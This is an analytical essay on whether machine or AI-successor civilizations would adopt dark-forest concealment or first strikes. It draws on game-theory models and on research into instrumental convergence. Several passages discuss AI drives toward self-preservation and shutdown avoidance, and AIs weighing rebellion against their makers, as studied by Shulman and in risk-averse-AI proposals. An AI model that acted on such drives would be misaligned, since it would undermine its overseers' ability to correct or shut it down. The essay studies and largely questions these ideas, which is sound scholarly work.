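# Whether post-biological and AI-successor civilizations would adopt dark-forest strategies

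## What is the dark-forest argument, and what is a post-biological civilization?

The dark-forest argument holds that if civilizations around different stars can find each other but have no way to establish trust, a civilization that wants to survive should hide and should destroy any other it finds. The name comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science-fiction writer Liu Cixin. People now discuss the argument mostly as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has found a trace of another technological civilization even though the galaxy looks old and large enough to have produced many. If Liu's reasoning is right, other civilizations may exist but be hiding.

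The aliens in Liu's novel are a biological species, but many writers on extraterrestrial life think that most old civilizations would be societies of machines that outlasted or replaced their biological makers. A *post-biological civilization* is one whose dominant intelligences are machines or uploaded minds, whatever became of its makers. An *AI-successor civilization* is a post-biological civilization that began as the artificial intelligence of a biological species and took over that species' role. "Machine civilization" is a short name for both. Such civilizations might last for a very long time, keep the same goals throughout and exist in many copies. It isn't obvious whether this would make them more or less inclined than a biological species to hide and attack.

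### Liu's premises

Liu (2015) introduces the argument's premises in *The Dark Forest, Prologue*, during a conversation at a graveside. The astrophysicist Ye Wenjie suggests that Luo Ji, an astronomer turned sociology teacher, invent a "cosmic sociology" and derive it from a few axioms, as Euclid did with geometry. She thinks this is possible because a society's internal complexity isn't visible from light-years away, so one can treat the whole civilization as a point. Her first axiom is that "survival is the primary need of civilization". Her second is that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays fixed. She also mentions two other ideas, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, but leaves before explaining either.

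*Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction of the argument by the blogger changkun, takes the survival axiom strictly, to mean that a civilization prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it doesn't, whatever else differs between them. The axiom about matter supplies a motive for conflict, which Discover's *China's Dark Forest Answer to Star Wars Optimism* describes as competition for limited resources once civilizations expand beyond their home planets. In changkun's model, however, finite matter plays no formal part and at most makes hostility more likely.

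Suppose two civilizations learn of each other. Neither can tell what the other intends, and a friendly message doesn't help, because a hostile civilization would send the same one. Even if A is peaceful and believes B is too, A has to wonder whether B believes A is peaceful, and whether B, being unsure, will attack to be safe. This is the chain of suspicion. On Earth, people can resolve such doubts by meeting, trading and watching each other for years, but between stars a single exchange may take centuries. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, add a difficulty from the philosophy of language. On the view they adopt, words get their meaning from use in a context, so strangers who exchange only signals couldn't come to understand each other.

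In the dark-forest argument, even a strong civilization cannot safely leave a weak one alone, because the weak one could advance suddenly, in a "technological explosion," and news between stars is always old. An observer a hundred light-years away sees its neighbor as it was a hundred years ago, and a weapon traveling at nearly the speed of light would need about another hundred years to arrive. By then the target would have had two centuries to advance since the moment observed, which is longer than humans have had radio.

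The two axioms alone don't establish the conclusion. changkun gives counterexamples in which both axioms hold and peace is still possible. Civilizations might be able to verify each other's intentions, or live under an enforced treaty. Strikes might nearly always fail, or the two sides might interact so often that cooperation benefits them more than attacking. The argument therefore depends on the added premises, which are open to doubt. In Liu's own prologue, the chain of suspicion would hardly start among the aliens on their way to Earth, because they think in electromagnetic waves that others of their kind can read at a distance, and they have trouble understanding the word "lying". Noahpinion's *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* objects to the unstated technological assumption that civilizations are naturally hidden from one another, which would be false if large civilizations were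 easy to see.

### Hiding and striking

Liu pictures the result as a forest full of armed hunters, each moving quietly because the others are armed too. In a passage from the novel that Naudé (2023) quotes in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, a hunter who finds another life can only "open fire and eliminate them". The image combines *concealment*, which means deliberately reducing the signs by which others could detect a civilization, with a *first strike*, an attack meant to remove a possible future threat before it acts. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) uses "Dark Forest" only for hiding and "Berserker" for a policy of sending out probes to destroy potential enemies. The term *dark-forest strategy* usually refers to either concealment or a first strike, or to both together.

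The argument for hiding is stronger. In changkun's model, a civilization does better to hide if the expected loss from broadcasting exceeds the benefits of contact plus the burden of hiding. That loss is the added chance of discovery, times the added risk of destruction that discovery brings, times the value of survival. If, for illustration, broadcasting adds a 1% chance of discovery and discovery adds a 10% chance of destruction, the expected loss is a thousandth of the value of the civilization's entire future, which is a large loss to accept for contact. The argument depends on some civilizations being hostile and on silence making a civilization harder to find, but not on peaceful civilizations attacking out of fear.

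An attack powerful enough to destroy a civilization may be visible to third civilizations, possibly ones the attacker has never detected, and they may respond to it. Naudé notes that a careful attacker would hesitate in case the strike gave away its own existence and location. Some well-developed versions of the argument leave out these onlookers. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) classifies such versions by their assumptions about the players, and two of the games it describes, both by Navarro and Pereau, include only Earth and the aliens' world, with each side aware of the other. The paper also quotes a revised dark-forest rule, under which a civilization that discovers another should reduce its contact with the outside and neither observe nor eliminate what it has found.

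### When does a first strike pay?

Naudé sets out a simple game, adapted from an earlier writer, in which an alien civilization has picked up a signal from Earth. Striking is its better choice, because a strike destroys Earth and removes the risk that Earth will later destroy it. But in this game the strike always succeeds and uses no resources, and nobody else sees it. A decision rule that lets these conditions vary is more useful.

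Let V be the value that a civilization puts on its own future. Let p be the chance that it suffers an attack if it refrains from striking, and d the chance that such an attack is fatal. A civilization that refrains loses its future with probability pd, so refraining is worth V(1 − pd). Striking costs some amount k and leaves a chance f of suffering an attack anyway, so it is worth V(1 − fd) − k. Striking is the better choice when

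V(1 − fd) − k > V(1 − pd).

Subtract V from both sides, rearrange, and divide by V. What remains is the strike condition:

d × (p − f) > k/V.

A strike is worthwhile only if it reduces a civilization's risk of death by more than the fraction of its total value that the civilization would lose by striking.

After a strike, the target may survive and hit back, or an onlooker may attack because of what it saw. Here s is the chance that the strike leaves the target unable to hit back, and w is the chance that an onlooker attacks because of the strike. The striker escapes both dangers with probability s(1 − w), so the probability that it does not is f = 1 − s(1 − w).

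Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but if, for illustration, s = 0.9 and w = 0.05, then f is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.145. If every attack is fatal (d = 1) and striking takes negligible resources, a civilization should strike only if it thinks its chance of suffering an attack is above 14.5 percent. This threshold is very sensitive to the inputs.

| Illustrative case | s | w | d | k/V | Strike only if p exceeds |
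|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.145 |
| Perfect, unseen, free strike | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreliable strike | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Watchful onlookers | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Costly strike | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.195 |
| Costly strike by a civilization that is hard to kill | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.395 |

The second row is Naudé's game, and there any suspicion at all justifies an attack.

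One might think that extinction is so bad that even a tiny risk of it justifies a strike. The condition doesn't bear this out. Raising V shrinks k/V toward zero, and there its influence ends, because the strike carries its own risk of extinction and a larger V makes that risk weigh more in the same proportion. changkun gets the same result in slightly different terms. There the threshold is 1 − q + K/(qM), where q is the chance that a strike succeeds, K its cost and M the loss from extinction, and no value of M, however large, brings it below 1 − q. (This is the strike condition without onlookers, with q standing in for both s and d.)

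The condition assumes that a target that survives always strikes back, that a successful strike removes the threat for good, and that cooperation brings no gains. If some survivors would not retaliate, f falls and striking looks better. The other two assumptions make striking look better than it may be. Destroying a home world may leave behind colonies that want revenge, which raises f, and any lost gains from trade or shared knowledge in effect add to k.

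A harder problem is that p depends partly on how much the other side fears an attack, which brings back the chain of suspicion. According to changkun, a peaceful civilization attacks if its fear exceeds its threshold. Suppose all civilizations share the threshold of 14.5 percent. If the base threat, meaning the chance that the other side attacks regardless, is 10 percent, no peaceful civilization attacks out of fear and the estimate stays at 10 percent. If the base threat is 20 percent, they all attack. In an earlier version, changkun defended the result that any base threat above zero tends to certainty, but has since withdrawn it. That calculation added the chance that a peaceful neighbor attacks out of fear, and mistakenly set that chance equal to the fear calculated so far. A base threat of 10 percent then rose to 19 percent, then 27, and passed 90 percent after twenty-one rounds.

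Even below the threshold, peace isn't guaranteed. If each side expects the other to strike, p is close to 1 for both, and both strike, as each expected. Naudé likens this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. changkun calls it a stag hunt, in which each party does best to match what it expects of the other, and this seems the better description. Mutual restraint is the better outcome for both, but attack is the safer choice when strikes usually succeed. In the starting case above, a civilization that has no idea what its neighbor will do, and so gives even odds, is far over the threshold. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis call this a Hobbesian trap, in which fear pushes both parties toward the safer-looking move and they may destroy each other although neither wanted a war.

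### Why expect machines?

In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) argues that we may live in a "postbiological universe", in which most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood. He estimates that intelligence could have appeared in the Milky Way four to five billion years ago, so another civilization could be vastly older than humanity's. Culture changes much faster than bodies do, and Dick holds that the central force behind cultural change is the drive to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence, which he calls the Intelligence Principle. On this view, a society that can raise its intelligence, for example by building artificial minds, will do so or suffer for not doing so. Dick concludes that a technological civilization that lasts more than a thousand years will almost certainly have become post-biological, and that only one civilization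 in a million is still biological.

The one-in-a-million figure is shaky because it compares a biological phase of about a thousand years with a machine phase of about a billion, when the only known technological civilization has had radio for little more than a century. Dick grants that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution, that he is extrapolating from current trends, and that his argument requires machines that can match human minds. He acknowledges that societies might restrain such technology on moral grounds, but answers that the restraints may lose their force in the longer term. That's plausible for any one society, since a thousand years is a long time to keep up a ban, but the figure holds only if the restraints fail almost everywhere.

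Alex De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tried to estimate how likely artificial intelligence is to dominate the Milky Way. He used the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying the rate of star formation, the fractions of cases that reach each later stage (planets, life, intelligence, technology), and the average lifetime of a technological civilization. Most of these factors are very uncertain, so De Visscher drew each one at random from a wide range and repeated this a hundred thousand times. He ran two linked versions of the equation, one for biological and one for artificial intelligence. The artificial version included an extra stage, because artificial intelligence has to be built. In his base case, artificial intelligence had a median lifetime of a million years, compared with a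 thousand for biological intelligence. Artificial intelligence dominated the Milky Way in 48.2 percent of runs, biological intelligence in 15.7 percent, and neither in the rest. When he raised the median lifetime of artificial intelligence to 100 million years, it dominated in 75 percent of runs.

De Visscher counts the galaxy as "dominated" by artificial intelligence whenever the equation yields more than one such intelligence, however many biological ones it also yields. In his second scenario, the two kinds have the same range of lifetimes and biological intelligences are roughly a hundred times more numerous, yet artificial intelligence dominates in 48.0 percent of runs and biological intelligence in 29.1 percent. He counts this way because he thinks self-replicating machines would cross the galaxy in long, fast jumps and soon be everywhere, though he calls his discussion of their behavior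 "speculative at best". The study therefore gives some reason to think that machine civilizations exist if technological civilizations are common, but he assumes that they would overshadow the biological ones. He also sets aside from the start the possibility that life almost never begins. When he tested a version in which it rarely does, the galaxy was empty of intelligence in about 95 percent of runs, dominated by artificial intelligence in 3.5 percent, and dominated by biological intelligence in 1.5 percent.

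Naudé expects the same, based on projecting the likely course of AI on Earth onto other planets, and cites Martin Rees and Seth Shostak among others who agree. Nobody has observed a civilization of either kind beyond Earth.

The expectation also leaves the dark-forest question open. Naudé combines it with Liu's argument and concludes that an alien AI would threaten humanity's existence. De Visscher thinks that such an AI would ignore biological species or study them, and that two AIs that met would merge. They disagree about what old machines would be like. Four possible traits are relevant here, and each is a conjecture.

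A machine civilization might have a long *time horizon*, meaning that it weighs consequences very far in the future when it makes decisions. One reason, according to Dick, is that machines could repair themselves and pass on all their knowledge to their successors, which he describes as effective immortality. A longer horizon makes V larger, but it also raises p because a neighbor has more time to become dangerous.

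A post-biological civilization might also have *value stability*, meaning that it would keep the same goals over very long periods. This also affects p, because a neighbor's peaceful intentions are more reassuring if they will last. But Dick attributes immortality to knowledge and expects machine minds to keep changing through cultural evolution, so his account gives little reason to expect stable goals.

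Copying is the trait with the clearest mechanical basis. De Visscher imagines an AI that tries to preserve itself because surviving helps it achieve its other aims (an instrumental goal), and so sets up stores of intelligence across thousands of light-years. This would give it *redundancy*, meaning enough separate copies or sites that the civilization survives the loss of some. Redundancy lowers d for the civilization that has it and s for anyone who attacks it.

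The last conjecture is that machines would have an unfamiliar attitude to risk. The strike condition compares expected values, so it treats the certain loss of a tenth of one's future as being as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it. Many people would not consider these equally bad, and a machine civilization might not either.

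## What would a machine civilization want, and how would it weigh risk?

Naudé makes the most direct case that machine civilizations would strike first. He expects any advanced civilization that humans meet to be an AI, and he uses two small game-theory models to argue that it would destroy Earth.

### Naudé's games

In the first game, Earth chooses whether to broadcast a signal or stay silent. If it broadcasts, a civilization at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, picks up the signal and can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike gives Earth a payoff of −1 and the aliens a positive payoff, g, for preventing a future attack from Earth. Every other outcome gives both sides zero. The solution starts from the last move. The aliens get g if they strike and zero otherwise, so they strike. Earth can foresee this, so it stays silent.

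The second game begins with the aliens already aware of Earth. They can strike or do nothing, and if they do nothing, Earth gets the same choice. Whoever strikes gets g, which is more than zero, and the victim gets −1. If nobody strikes, both get zero. Earth prefers g to zero, so the aliens expect it to attack if they do nothing. Even if they are sure that Earth is peaceful, they do better by striking.

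These results follow directly from the payoffs. The amount g is meant to be the value of preventing an attack, yet the aliens receive it even when Earth would never have attacked. Earth can also receive it by destroying the aliens at the end of the game, when no further attack is possible. Contact has no value for either side, so Earth gains nothing from a broadcast even if the aliens are friendly. The game also never lets the victim of a strike retaliate.

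If a striker instead runs a 14.5 percent risk of destruction, as in the starting case, striking is worth 0.855g − 0.145, which is positive only if g is above about 0.17. If g is 0.1, Earth has no reason to strike at the end of the second game. The aliens can work this out, and since they have no reason to strike either, both civilizations survive.

The payoffs in both games would be the same if the aliens were biological, and in the second game humans have the same payoffs as the aliens. Naudé uses AI to explain what aliens might be able to do. An old AI could hide well and could destroy a young civilization from far away, perhaps by broadcasting a computer program that takes over any machine that downloads it. With such abilities, a strike would require fewer resources and be more reliable, which lowers k and raises s, but this doesn't explain why an AI would want to destroy anyone.

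### Survival as a means to other ends

A better argument starts from what almost any agent needs. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a general version, instrumental convergence, which holds that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is the plainest example. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that an agent that no longer exists can't fetch coffee or make paperclips, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay in existence. Resources and information also help with a wide range of goals. Bostrom's list includes keeping one's present goals too, though *A Timing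 Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires this.

This argument suits aliens well because it requires only that they have goals and choose effective ways to achieve them. They don't have to feel fear, resemble humans or have evolved.

In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane applies this reasoning to extraterrestrial civilizations of every kind, including post-biological ones. Lane argues that whatever else such a civilization wants, it will want to survive and to acquire resources. But moving matter between stars takes more resources than producing it at home, and a civilization with abundant energy and good recycling would need little from elsewhere. Information is much easier to move, and a living planet holds a great deal of it. An advanced civilization's two general goals therefore become removing threats to its existence and gathering information.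 Other civilizations matter to both because they are the most serious threats and also rich sources of information.

Lane imagines a debate within such a civilization between Defenders, who care most about safety, and Explorers, who care most about knowledge. The Defenders would veto any deliberate signal, but the two groups could agree on secret observation. Even a civilization that had decided to destroy its neighbor would spy on it first to avoid surprises. In one strategy Lane describes, self-copying probes spread out at an average of 1 percent of the speed of light and cover the disc of the galaxy in about five million years. Each watches the planets in its region and sends another probe to any that look likely to produce a technological civilization. The second probe judges how dangerous the planet is. If the danger isn't immediate, the probe collects information for as long as that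 is safe, and the civilization ends the threat only if the target advances too far.

In Lane's account, the goals of survival and resource acquisition support surveillance first, with extermination only as a fallback. The strike condition gives much the same result, because destroying a source of information adds to k, while watching a neighbor closely improves the estimate of p and still allows a later strike. But waiting is safe only if the watcher stays well ahead. Lane assumes that the target is far less advanced and that only one advanced civilization is active in a region at a time. Two civilizations at the same level couldn't count on staying ahead, and either might lose its chance to strike while it watched. The hypothesis is therefore more useful for predicting how an old civilization would treat a young one than how two old ones would treat each other.

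There isn't much evidence to test Lane's argument against. He predicts that humans will receive no deliberate signal and see no widespread colonization. This fits what astronomers have found so far, but an empty galaxy would look the same. Lane also predicts that alien probes are probably already active on or near Earth. He admits that no decisive evidence supports this and attributes the lack of evidence to the visitors' skill at concealment, which makes the prediction very hard to refute.

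### From survival to extermination

Lane moves quickly from the claim that removing threats would be useful to the claim that a civilization would do it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a similar move in arguments about AI and humanity. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
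- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad thinks that the usual arguments fall well short of establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, a machine civilization may be safer without its neighbor, and may want to be safe, but not enough to kill everyone on another planet.

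Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent moving around a map of possible states, each with its own reward. For most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the agent does best by going where more options remain open, and so by avoiding shutdown, which is a dead end. Thorstad adds to the map a large closed region called Dreamland, where an agent can wander forever among harmless states such as counting sheep. By the same method, most agents would enter Dreamland and never leave. If that seems silly because a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states isn't a good guide to how agents would treat shutdown either. Even an agent that avoids shutdown may have no wish to harm anyone.

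In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what one could predict about a superintelligent agent if one knew nothing about its desires and treated them as a random draw from every possible set. For any two acts in a single decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But when there are more than two options or a series of choices, Gallow finds that the agent is somewhat more likely to pick acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later.

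Gallow shows that the bias toward later choices is not the same as a bias toward staying alive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, and so on. Many more plans begin with playing than with stopping, so an agent with random desires will probably play. The bias toward leaving less to chance is also hard to turn into an argument for killing. Destroying an unpredictable neighbor might make the future more predictable, but the outcome of the attempt depends on how the neighbor and any onlookers react.

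Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities over outcomes it can bring about, and proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose more power than less, in several precise senses. He also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of situations, so in many cases the thesis gives no prediction. The thesis is most informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. That chance would tempt most expected-utility maximizers, unless they already expect things to go very well without such power or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. The thesis predicts much less in a world with many powerful rivals, where nobody can hope to control everything.

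If Tarsney is right, the appeal of a first strike depends partly on how many civilizations the galaxy contains. A civilization might gain control of the whole galaxy by destroying a single weak rival, but if it had an unknown number of rivals, it would still have to deal with the others, some of which may have seen the strike.

These criticisms don't show that machine civilizations would be peaceful. *AI prediction case study 5* distinguishes two readings of Omohundro's argument, that a generic AI *could* end up with these drives and that it very likely *would*, and finds strong evidence for the weaker one. Even that could matter across a galaxy because, as Lane observes, one civilization that acts on dark-forest reasoning is enough to make the galaxy a dark forest for all the others. If fifty civilizations each independently have a 5 percent chance of attacking anyone they find, the chance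 that at least one does is 92 percent. But any particular neighbor still has only a 5 percent chance of being an attacker, which is below the 14.5 percent needed to justify a strike in the starting case. A few hostile civilizations would therefore give the others good reason to hide, but not to attack whomever they meet.

### Designed goals, survivors and human instincts

An AI-successor civilization began as an AI that humans or aliens built, and its builders might have left out self-preservation or trained the AI to override it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes an AI whose core objective includes obedience or human safety. It accepts shutdown because resisting would violate that objective and leave it worse off by its own standards.

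A civilization descended from an AI that would switch itself off at its makers' request might still defend itself against strangers. An AI that cares about its makers' safety has a strong reason to defend them, and to survive so that it can. To make the civilization peaceful, its makers would have needed to give it goals that forbid attacking its neighbors, or at least some concern for the neighbors' welfare.

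One might reply that such goals wouldn't last, because civilizations that fail to protect themselves die out before they are old enough for anyone to meet. Naudé cites the related ideas that natural selection may favor civilizations that expand, and that even a peaceful species might be wise to colonize its surroundings in case a hostile one evolves elsewhere. This is a fair answer to Gallow. The goals of a civilization that has lasted a billion years aren't a random draw, so we should expect old civilizations to care more about survival than possible minds do in general.

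But selection for survival doesn't always favor attacking. Suppose civilizations meet others repeatedly, and each encounter kills 14.5 percent of those that strike and 10 percent of those that refrain. After ten encounters, 21 percent of the strikers survive, compared with 35 percent of those that refrain. If each encounter instead kills 20 percent of those that refrain, only 11 percent of them survive, compared with 21 percent of the strikers. Strikers outlast the others exactly when the strike condition favors striking, assuming strikes are free and attacks are fatal. Selection could still favor a riskier policy if destroying neighbors let a civilization expand and multiply much faster, though expansion may also make it easier to see.

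Human attitudes to strangers evolved under selection pressures different from any that AIs have faced. Naudé concedes that his argument may project these attitudes onto machines. He cites Gale and colleagues, who suggest that superintelligent AIs might not see one another as threats or as resources to consume, and might do better to collaborate or stay out of each other's way. Lane, however, thinks empathy is unlikely to extend to wholly unrelated beings, because it evolved among members of the same species. A machine civilization could lack both fear and empathy. It might then judge the danger from a neighbor more calmly than humans would, and have fewer scruples about acting on that judgment.

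Group loyalty can similarly both motivate violence and deter it. People will sometimes avenge their group at great cost to themselves, and the expectation of revenge can deter an attacker. A machine that cared only about future results might see no point in retaliating after a strike had ruined it, which would make it a safer target. It could fix this by setting up weapons that retaliate automatically. But these would deter only attackers who knew about them, and a civilization in hiding can't easily announce them.

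### When attitudes to risk make a difference

Two civilizations with the same goals might still choose differently if one were more willing to take risks. Expected utility is the standard way to describe this. An expected-utility maximizer gives each outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. If utility rises in proportion to resources, the agent is neutral about risk and cares only about the average amount it will get. If each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before, the agent is risk-averse and will often prefer a smaller certain amount to a larger uncertain one.

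None of this affects a choice in which the only possible outcomes are survival and destruction. If survival has a utility of 1 and destruction has a utility of 0, a 90 percent chance of survival has an expected utility of 0.9, and an 80 percent chance has an expected utility of 0.8. Changing the two utilities doesn't change the order as long as survival has the higher one. Every expected-utility maximizer that wants to survive will therefore choose the option with the best chance of survival. The same is true of decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes, provided that they always favor a better chance of survival. So if a strike would affect only a civilization's chance of survival, a timid civilization and a bold one with the same beliefs will make the same choice.

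Attitudes to risk start to matter when the amount of resources can vary. Suppose, again for illustration, that a civilization can either hide, with a 95 percent chance of keeping 1 unit of resources, or remove its rivals and expand, with a 60 percent chance of getting 100 units. Failure in either case means destruction and a utility of zero. If utility is linear, so that it equals the amount of resources, hiding has an expected utility of 0.95 and expanding has one of 60. A civilization with linear utility would expand even if its chance of success were only 1 percent.

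Now suppose that the civilization has *satiable goals*, meaning goals that it can almost fully meet with modest resources. For example, let the utility of x units be x/(x + 0.1). A tenth of a unit gives a utility of 0.5, halfway to the maximum of 1, while 1 unit gives 0.91 and 100 units give 0.999. Hiding is then worth 0.95 × 0.91, or 0.86, and expanding is worth 0.60, so the civilization hides.

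The result depends on how little is enough. The table replaces 0.1 with other amounts.

| Units needed for half satisfaction | Value of hiding | Value of removing rivals and expanding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.60 | Hide |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.60 | Hide |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.59 | Expand |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 | Expand |

The switch comes at about 0.59 units. In this example, a civilization still prefers to fight for more if what it already has would leave it only half satisfied.

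Tarsney's proof that power can't always be ranked relies on a similar contrast, between agents that want protection from a few bad outcomes and agents that want to make a rare good one more likely. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of any one to 25 percent, leaving the rest at about 8 percent each. An "easy to please" agent, which is content with every outcome except one, is certain to be satisfied if it rules out the bad one and has a 92 percent chance under the second option. A "hard to please" agent, which wants only one of the ten, has an 11 percent chance of getting it under the first option and 25 percent under the second.

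Satiable civilizations can still be dangerous. In the example, the satiable civilization hides because hiding offers a better chance of survival than fighting. If hiding offered only a 50 percent chance and fighting still offered 60 percent, it would fight too. Satiable goals remove most of the motive for conquest, but not the motive to destroy a neighbor that seems likely to attack. They can also make such a strike easier to justify, because a civilization that needs little loses little utility by using up resources. Suppose that a strike uses up half of a civilization's single unit of resources. With linear utility, k/V is 0.5, so the strike has to reduce the risk of death by more than 50 percentage points to be worthwhile. With the satiable function, losing half the unit lowers utility from 0.91 to 0.83, or about 8 percent, so a reduction of slightly more than 8 points is enough.

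Circumstances can also change how much risk an agent takes. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies AI agents that have to stop when their resources run out, and finds that this pressure can make them either risk-averse or risk-seeking. An agent with just enough to live on will avoid gambles that might ruin it, while one that will run out anyway has nothing to lose by gambling. A machine civilization with a secure supply of energy might therefore be very cautious, but might attack if it thought its supply was about to fail.

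### Worst-case reasoning

Some decision rules are based only on the worst possible outcomes, regardless of their probability. The best known is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This may seem to favor striking first, since the worst outcome of leaving a neighbor alone is extinction. Lane quotes US Vice President Dick Cheney to support the view that a civilization would respond decisively to any threat to its existence. Cheney said in 2001 that the government should respond to a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty.

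But striking can also end in extinction. Both options have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Cheney's rule has the same problem. In the starting case, there is a 5 percent chance that an onlooker responds to a strike. If a civilization treats a 1 percent threat from its neighbor as certain, it should treat this larger threat as certain too, and then it expects to die whatever it does.

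A civilization could break the tie by choosing the option that makes extinction less likely, but it would then need the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid. Maximin does recommend a strike in Naudé's second game, where nothing can harm the striker. It also gives an answer if a civilization has so many separate sites that no attack could destroy them all. But when both options could be fatal, a cautious civilization still has to estimate p and f.

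### Risk-averse AI

AI safety researchers have studied the same choice from the perspective of people trying to make an AI prefer cooperation to rebellion. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, treats an AI's decision to attack as a comparison between the expected utility of cooperating and that of an attack that might succeed or fail. If people can't build reliably safe AIs, they might still reduce the danger by building ones whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and by making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it could get from a successful attack.

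The earlier numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose that cooperation gives an AI 1 unit for certain, a successful rebellion gives it 100, and a failed one gives it nothing. An AI with linear utility should rebel if its chance of success is above 1 percent, while one with the satiable function should rebel only if the chance is above 91 percent.

*Risk-Averse AIs* develops a similar proposal. Even with the wrong goals, a risk-averse AI would prefer a high chance of a modest payment to a low chance of a successful rebellion, so in many circumstances people could pay it not to rebel. The paper expresses cautious optimism about training AIs to be risk-averse, mainly because risk aversion is a broad target and is easy to reward accurately.

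In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four language models to be risk-averse. They wrote a "constitution" describing an agent with constant absolute risk aversion over its resources, meaning that its willingness to accept a given gamble doesn't depend on how much it already has. They then trained the models to behave like this agent, without showing them the decision format of the test benchmark. The resulting models were competitive with models trained directly on that format, and two of the four generalized better to unfamiliar cases. The choice of model and the amount of training text influenced the outcome most.

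A standard utility function with constant absolute risk aversion is 1 − e^(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion to risk. In a choice between hiding and expanding, this function favors hiding once α is above about 1. Dhoot and colleagues' results suggest that developers can give current models a disposition of this general kind, though only two of the four models showed the advantage in generalizing, and a benchmark is very different from a decision about war. The results also can't show whether an AI would keep the disposition after it had replaced its makers and redesigned itself many times.

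Applying the idea to civilizations raises a further difficulty. In the deals these proposals describe, the AI receives a payment for keeping the peace. Two civilizations around different stars wouldn't need to pay each other, since each has its own star's resources, and a risk-averse civilization would have little reason to gamble those for more. But it would still have to judge whether its neighbor was about to attack. If it thought an attack was likely and that striking first offered a better chance of survival, its aversion to losing what it had would be a reason to strike.

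## Does a longer time horizon favour striking first?

A longer time horizon can favour either peace or a first strike. A civilization that plans for the next million years has more to lose in a war than one that plans for the next thousand, and more time to profit from good relations with a neighbour. But its plans also cover a longer period in which that neighbour might turn on it.

### Cooperation between patient players

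The usual argument that patience promotes peace relies on a repeated, two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T = 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But if the rounds continue forever, each player can threaten to stop cooperating for good once the other defects.

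Whether this threat works depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to a benefit one round later relative to the same benefit now. Cooperating forever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Defecting earns T once and P in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

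δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, δ has to be at least 0.5.

A round between two civilizations 50 light-years apart lasts 100 years, the time a message and its reply take, so a traitor could enjoy its gains for a century before it felt any response. Cooperation fails if a civilization discounts the future at 1 percent a year, because a benefit 100 years away then has a weight of only 0.37. At 0.001 percent a year, the weight is 0.999 and cooperation holds. It is possible at that rate even with a round trip of 69,000 years.

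Some experimental evidence supports this effect. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, laboratory players repeated a Prisoner's Dilemma that had a set chance of continuing after each round, which imitates an endless game. A greater chance of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behavior, by about as much as theory predicts.

But patience doesn't guarantee cooperation. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, explain that when the future matters enough, the set of equilibria is typically almost unrestricted. Permanent hostility is one of them, because if each player expects the other to defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating alone.

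A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a human might also experience a century's delay as 100,000 years. If it discounts by experienced time, even a rate of 0.001 percent per experienced year brings the weight back down to 0.37. But it could just as well discount by calendar years, so fast thinking doesn't by itself make it impatient.

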